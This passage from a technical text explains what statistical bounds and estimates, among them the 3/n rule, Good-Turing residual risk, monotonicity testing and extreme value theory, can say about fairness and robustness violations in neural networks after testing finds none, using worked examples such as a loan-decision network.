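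The 21% power applies to networks trained to defeat the attacks, and the 92% to a benchmark with many easy cases. A tester can plant violations of several sizes and report the power for each, but nobody knows how large or well hidden any violations in an untested network are.

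## Statistical bounds after an unsuccessful search

The detection power of most searches is unknown, but a simple formula gives it for random sampling. A tester who draws inputs independently and finds no violation can therefore say how common violations might still be, without knowing the network's structure.

### The 3/n bound

Let $q$ be the violation rate, which is the probability that one random draw reveals a violation. The probability that $n$ independent draws all miss is $(1-q)^n$. This equals 5% when

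$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

where the 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.00$. If the violation rate were higher than this, $n$ draws would find a violation more than 95% of the time. A tester who finds none can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about $3/n$. After 1,000 draws the bound is 0.3%. (Themis's formula would give a margin of error of zero after the same result, which is far too optimistic.)

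The 95% is the method's reliability over many uses, not the probability that this particular network's rate is below 0.3%. That probability also depends on what the tester believed before the search.

A rate of 0.3% can still mean many inputs. Du and Chen report that their datasets have between 9.2 million and $4.13 \times 10^{15}$ possible inputs. If the tester samples uniformly and finds no violation in 1,000 draws, the bound still allows about 27,500 violating inputs in the smallest domain and about 12 trillion in the largest. Lowering the bound to less than one input in the smallest domain would take about 27.6 million draws, three times the number of inputs. Checking every input once would take less computation and give a certain answer.

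### The bound covers only the sampled distribution

Suppose the applicants at one branch of a bank have incomes spread evenly from 40 to 100. The loan network never discriminates among them, so a tester can get as low a bound as they like by sampling enough of them. At another branch, where incomes are spread evenly from 20 to 40, 37.5% of applicants would get a different decision if their sex were changed. The bound from the first branch doesn't apply to the second, and it would stop being correct even at the first if that branch began to attract poorer applicants.

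The bound also depends on what counts as one draw. Huang and colleagues drew about 10,000 combinations of a customer and a random age for the bank network BM2 and found no violation, which bounds the share of violating combinations at roughly 0.03%. If only one age in 70 changes the decision for each affected customer, up to 2% of customers could still be open to discrimination. The tester can avoid this gap by trying every age for each customer drawn.

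### Why guided searches lose the bound

The formula multiplies the probabilities of $n$ misses, so it is valid only if the draws are independent. In a guided search, each input depends on earlier ones. Suppose a tester starts at an income of 80 in the loan network and takes 100 steps, each randomly up or down by 1. The walk will almost certainly stay above 32.5 and find nothing. The formula would give a bound of 3%, although 7.5% of incomes are discriminatory. With 100 independent draws, the chance of finding no discriminatory income would be about 0.04%.

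Whole searches can be independent even when the inputs within each search are not. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 seeds independently and runs the same guided search from each, passing no information between searches. If all of them fail, the tester can say that at most 0.3% of seeds lead this search to a violation. Each search checks its own seed first, so the same bound applies to the share of seeds that are themselves violations. The guided steps make finding a violation more likely, but if they find none, the bound on the violation rate is no lower than it would be from checking the seeds alone. Even this bound does not apply to AEQUITAS, because it carries its learned probabilities over from one seed to the next.

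### Residual risk

People who use fuzzing, which automatically tests software on large numbers of generated inputs, have the same problem. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a company whose fuzzer helps to certify medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough, so individual security researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

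Böhme proposes to estimate the residual risk, the probability that the next input exposes an error when none has done so yet. The idea comes from ecology. Biologists who sample insects in a forest want to know how likely the next insect is to belong to a new species. In testing, a "species" is some behaviour of the program, such as taking a particular branch. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability of a new species is

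$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n},$$

where $f_1$ is the number of species seen exactly once in $n$ tests. Many species seen only once suggest that many others remain unseen. If an error counts as a species of its own, then the probability of finding a new species is at least as large as the probability of finding a new error. *STADS* (2018) develops this framework in full.

This is only an estimate, and it can be too low when a search has failed. Suppose a tester of the loan network draws 20 random incomes and treats each of the three feasible pairs of activation patterns as a species, with discrimination as a fourth. The tester sees each of the three at least twice and finds no discrimination. Then $f_1$ and the estimate are both zero, but the next draw has a 7.5% chance of being discriminatory. The Good-Turing estimate works on average over many campaigns, but that average includes campaigns that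 hit the discriminatory species exactly once. The formula for independent draws gives an upper bound of 14%, which is much higher but holds here.

The estimate can also be far too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the 100th test enters a long, rarely visited part of a program. The number of code elements seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, so the formula gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. They instead count the tests that contain at least one element seen once. Three of the 100 tests do, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, this correction reduced the median error to a fifth of its previous value. I expect neuron coverage to need it too, since one unusual input can switch on many neurons for the first time.

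These bounds still assume independent draws. Coverage-guided fuzzers add promising inputs to their pool and mutate them, so the probability of reaching a given error rises during the search. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. They found that the ordinary estimators substantially underestimate the risk here, and that an engineer who trusts them might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

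Their remedy relies on the sampling distribution changing only when the pool does. One estimator, as Lee and Böhme explain, uses only the tests since a recent addition to the pool. Another estimates the risk separately for each seed in the pool and weights each estimate by the probability that the fuzzer picks that seed. Suppose the fuzzer picks two seeds equally often. One has produced 100 tests and two species seen once, for an estimate of 2%. The other has produced 8 tests and no such species, so the formula uses $1/(8+2)$, or 10%. The overall estimate is 6%. The second estimator performed best in the experiments by Böhme and colleagues, while the first sometimes underestimated the risk.

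Even a perfect estimate of residual risk would describe only what this search is likely to find next. On the loan network with rounded incomes, a gradient search that starts at 50 keeps testing 50. Its residual risk is therefore zero, even though about 8% of incomes are discriminatory.

### Testing monotonicity on binary features

For monotonicity, theory can say how many violating pairs a badly behaved function must have. Suppose a model makes a yes-or-no decision from $d$ features, each 0 or 1, and the decision must never change from yes to no when a feature goes from 0 to 1. Goldreich, Goldwasser and colleagues, in *Testing Monotinicity* (2000), call a function $\varepsilon$-far from monotone if every monotone function differs from it on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. (Here $\varepsilon$ is a share of inputs and not a distance between two of them.)

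Their test draws random neighbouring pairs, which differ in exactly one feature, and rejects the function if any pair violates monotonicity. It never rejects a monotone function. To see why it usually catches one that is far from monotone, consider repairing the function one feature at a time:

1. For the first feature, find every neighbouring pair that violates monotonicity in that feature, and swap the two decisions.
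2. Do the same for each other feature in turn. One can show that swapping along one feature never increases the number of violating pairs along another.
3. After all $d$ rounds, the function is monotone.

Each swap changes two decisions, so if the function started with $V$ violating neighbouring pairs, the repair changed at most $2V$ decisions. If the function was $\varepsilon$-far from monotone, the repair must have changed more than $\varepsilon 2^d$ decisions, so $V > \varepsilon 2^{d-1}$. There are $d\,2^{d-1}$ neighbouring pairs, so the fraction that are violations is greater than $\varepsilon/d$.

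The $3/n$ bound then gives the number of draws. With 20 features and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a function that differs from every monotone function on more than 1% of inputs has violations in more than one neighbouring pair in 2,000. A sample of 6,000 random neighbouring pairs therefore includes a violation at least 95% of the time. If the sample includes none, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the function is within 1% of some monotone function. This is a stronger result than a violation rate because it bounds the fraction of decisions that would have to change to make the function monotone.

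This result is much weaker than monotonicity, however. With 20 features there are about a million inputs, so the decisions on about 10,000 of them could still be wrong. Suppose a bank uses 20 favourable criteria and approves everyone except applicants who meet all 20. Changing one decision would make this rule monotone. Only 20 of the roughly 10.5 million neighbouring pairs are violations, and a sample of 6,000 random pairs would include one about 1% of the time. The result also weights all combinations of features equally, including those that few real applicants have.

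Later tests need fewer queries than earlier ones when there are many features, because their query count grows only roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$ for a fixed $\varepsilon$. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) $n^{1/2}$ queries* that no test can do much better in the worst case, even if it chooses each query using all the earlier answers. Guidance can help on particular networks, but it can't remove this limit for every function.

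### Extrapolating to the worst case

If the output is a score, the tester may want to know the largest change that the protected attribute can cause. The largest change in a sample is only a lower bound on this maximum. Testers can use extreme value theory to estimate larger values by extrapolating from the largest observed ones, as meteorologists do when they estimate the hottest day in a century from shorter records.

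Monjezi, Kreinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory*, apply it to individual discrimination. For each person, they change the protected attribute and measure how much the probability of a favourable outcome rises. A rise means that the person's actual group membership puts them at a disadvantage. The method then works as follows:

1. It takes the 10 to 50 largest rises in a group and uses their spread to test whether the tail of the distribution looks suitable for extrapolation.
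2. If the test fails, it generates more realistic records and tries again, for up to 20 minutes.
3. It fits a generalised extreme value distribution to the largest rises. This distribution has a location, a scale and a shape. A negative shape means that the tail ends at a finite value, a shape near zero means that it falls off exponentially, and a positive shape means that very large values remain likely.
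4. It computes return levels, which are the largest rises to expect within a given number of queries.

The tests used a network trained on Census Income, before and after a standard method for reducing bias was applied. The table gives the return levels for white and black people.

| Queries | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
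| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

The bias-reduction method lowered a common measure of the difference in error rates between groups from 0.05 to 0.02, but it made the extreme cases far worse. A tester who looked only at averages would have missed this. Across all the experiments, methods that target average fairness significantly increased worst-case discrimination in 35% of cases.

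The extrapolation is much less convincing as a bound on what a search might have missed. It assumes that the draws are independent and come from the same distribution, that the threshold for "extreme" is high enough, and that the tail keeps its shape beyond the largest observation. Passing the test is weaker evidence if more data were generated until it passed. The published test also has a problem because it compares the standard deviation of the largest rises with their mean. If the 50 largest all lie between 0.2 and 0.5, the standard deviation can't exceed 0.15 and the mean is at least 0.2, so the test passes automatically. The comparison makes sense only for the amounts by which the rises exceed the threshold, which is presumably the intended version.

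Monjezi and colleagues report a usable fit in 76 of 80 combinations of model, dataset and group. In 62 of these the shape was negative, and they conclude that extrapolation is possible for any number of queries. But a finite limit need not be an informative one. For black people in the original Census network, the fitted location, scale and shape were 0.28, 0.08 and $-0.08$, which puts the end of the tail at

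$$0.28 + \frac{0.08}{0.08} = 1.28 .$$

A probability can't rise by more than 1, so this limit rules out nothing. For white people the limit is about 0.53.

No fit can reveal a separate region that contains no sampled points. For example, the protected attribute might change a network's score by at most 0.1 for everyone except one person in a million, for whom the change is 0.9. A sample of 25,000 people would miss that exception about 97.5% of the time, and the largest sampled changes would then form a smooth tail that ends near 0.1.

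CLEVER, a robustness measure that Weng, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, has a similar problem. It estimates a lower bound on how far an input must move before its class can change, but doesn't guarantee that bound. It samples gradients around the input, uses extreme value theory to estimate the steepest slope nearby, and divides the predicted class's lead by that slope. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed that misleading gradients can make the estimate too large. On the loan network with rounded incomes, for example, every sampled slope is zero, so the estimated safe distance is infinite, even for an applicant whose decision would change if their income changed by a few hundred dollars.

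### Combining attacks with random samples

A tester can still use an attack within a statistical test if the attack on each record doesn't depend on the other records. Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021) do this in *Statistical Inference for Individual Fairness*. They draw records at random and use gradients to change each one in ways that shouldn't matter for a fair decision. They then measure how much this raises the network's loss and compute a confidence interval for the average effect. Standard statistical methods apply because the records are independent, which makes the attack results independent too.

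The interval describes the average effect of this attack. If the attack gets stuck, the average will be too low, and even a correct average can be small when the network treats a few people very badly. A result that isn't statistically significant also doesn't show that the network is fair, since the sample may have been too small.

Other fairness tests use random samples to compare whole groups. *Wasserstein Projection Distance for Fairness Testing of Regression Models* (Li, Park and Dao Duc, 2026) tests, for example, whether a model's average prediction is the same for two groups. The paper distinguishes this from searches for discriminatory inputs, which can show that a violation exists but don't measure differences between groups. Equal averages can also hide individual discrimination, as they nearly did in the decision tree that Galhotra and colleagues tested.

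For global robustness, the tester can sample base inputs and ask what share of them have a violating partner nearby. Li and colleagues, who developed ACE, want an estimate that lies within a chosen error $\eta$ of the true share with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality shows that

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2\eta^2}$$

independent base inputs are enough. For an error of one percentage point at 95% confidence, that is about 18,400. This covers any true share. If none of the base inputs has a violating partner, about 300 are enough to show that the share is at most 1%.

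Both figures hold only if the tester can tell whether a base input has a violating partner, which is difficult. ACE therefore only estimates whether more than a small share of the points around a base input are violating partners. Its experiments used 800 characters, for which Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of nearly five percentage points, not counting any error in the estimates for individual characters.

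Li and colleagues argue that the normal distribution behind those estimates should fit when the radius is small and the gradients are bounded, because the change in the margin is then close to a sum of many small contributions from separate pixels. But violations lie in the far tail, where a small departure from normality can change the estimate by a large factor, so the correction from multilevel splitting matters.

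gRoMA, a tool by Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), takes a similar approach to one output class at a time. It samples inputs from the class, perturbs each of them at random, and uses a normal distribution to estimate how likely a perturbation is to cause a confident misclassification. It then averages these probabilities over the inputs and bounds the statistical error of the average. The result is an estimate of how often random perturbations would fool the network, not of how hard a deliberate attack would be.
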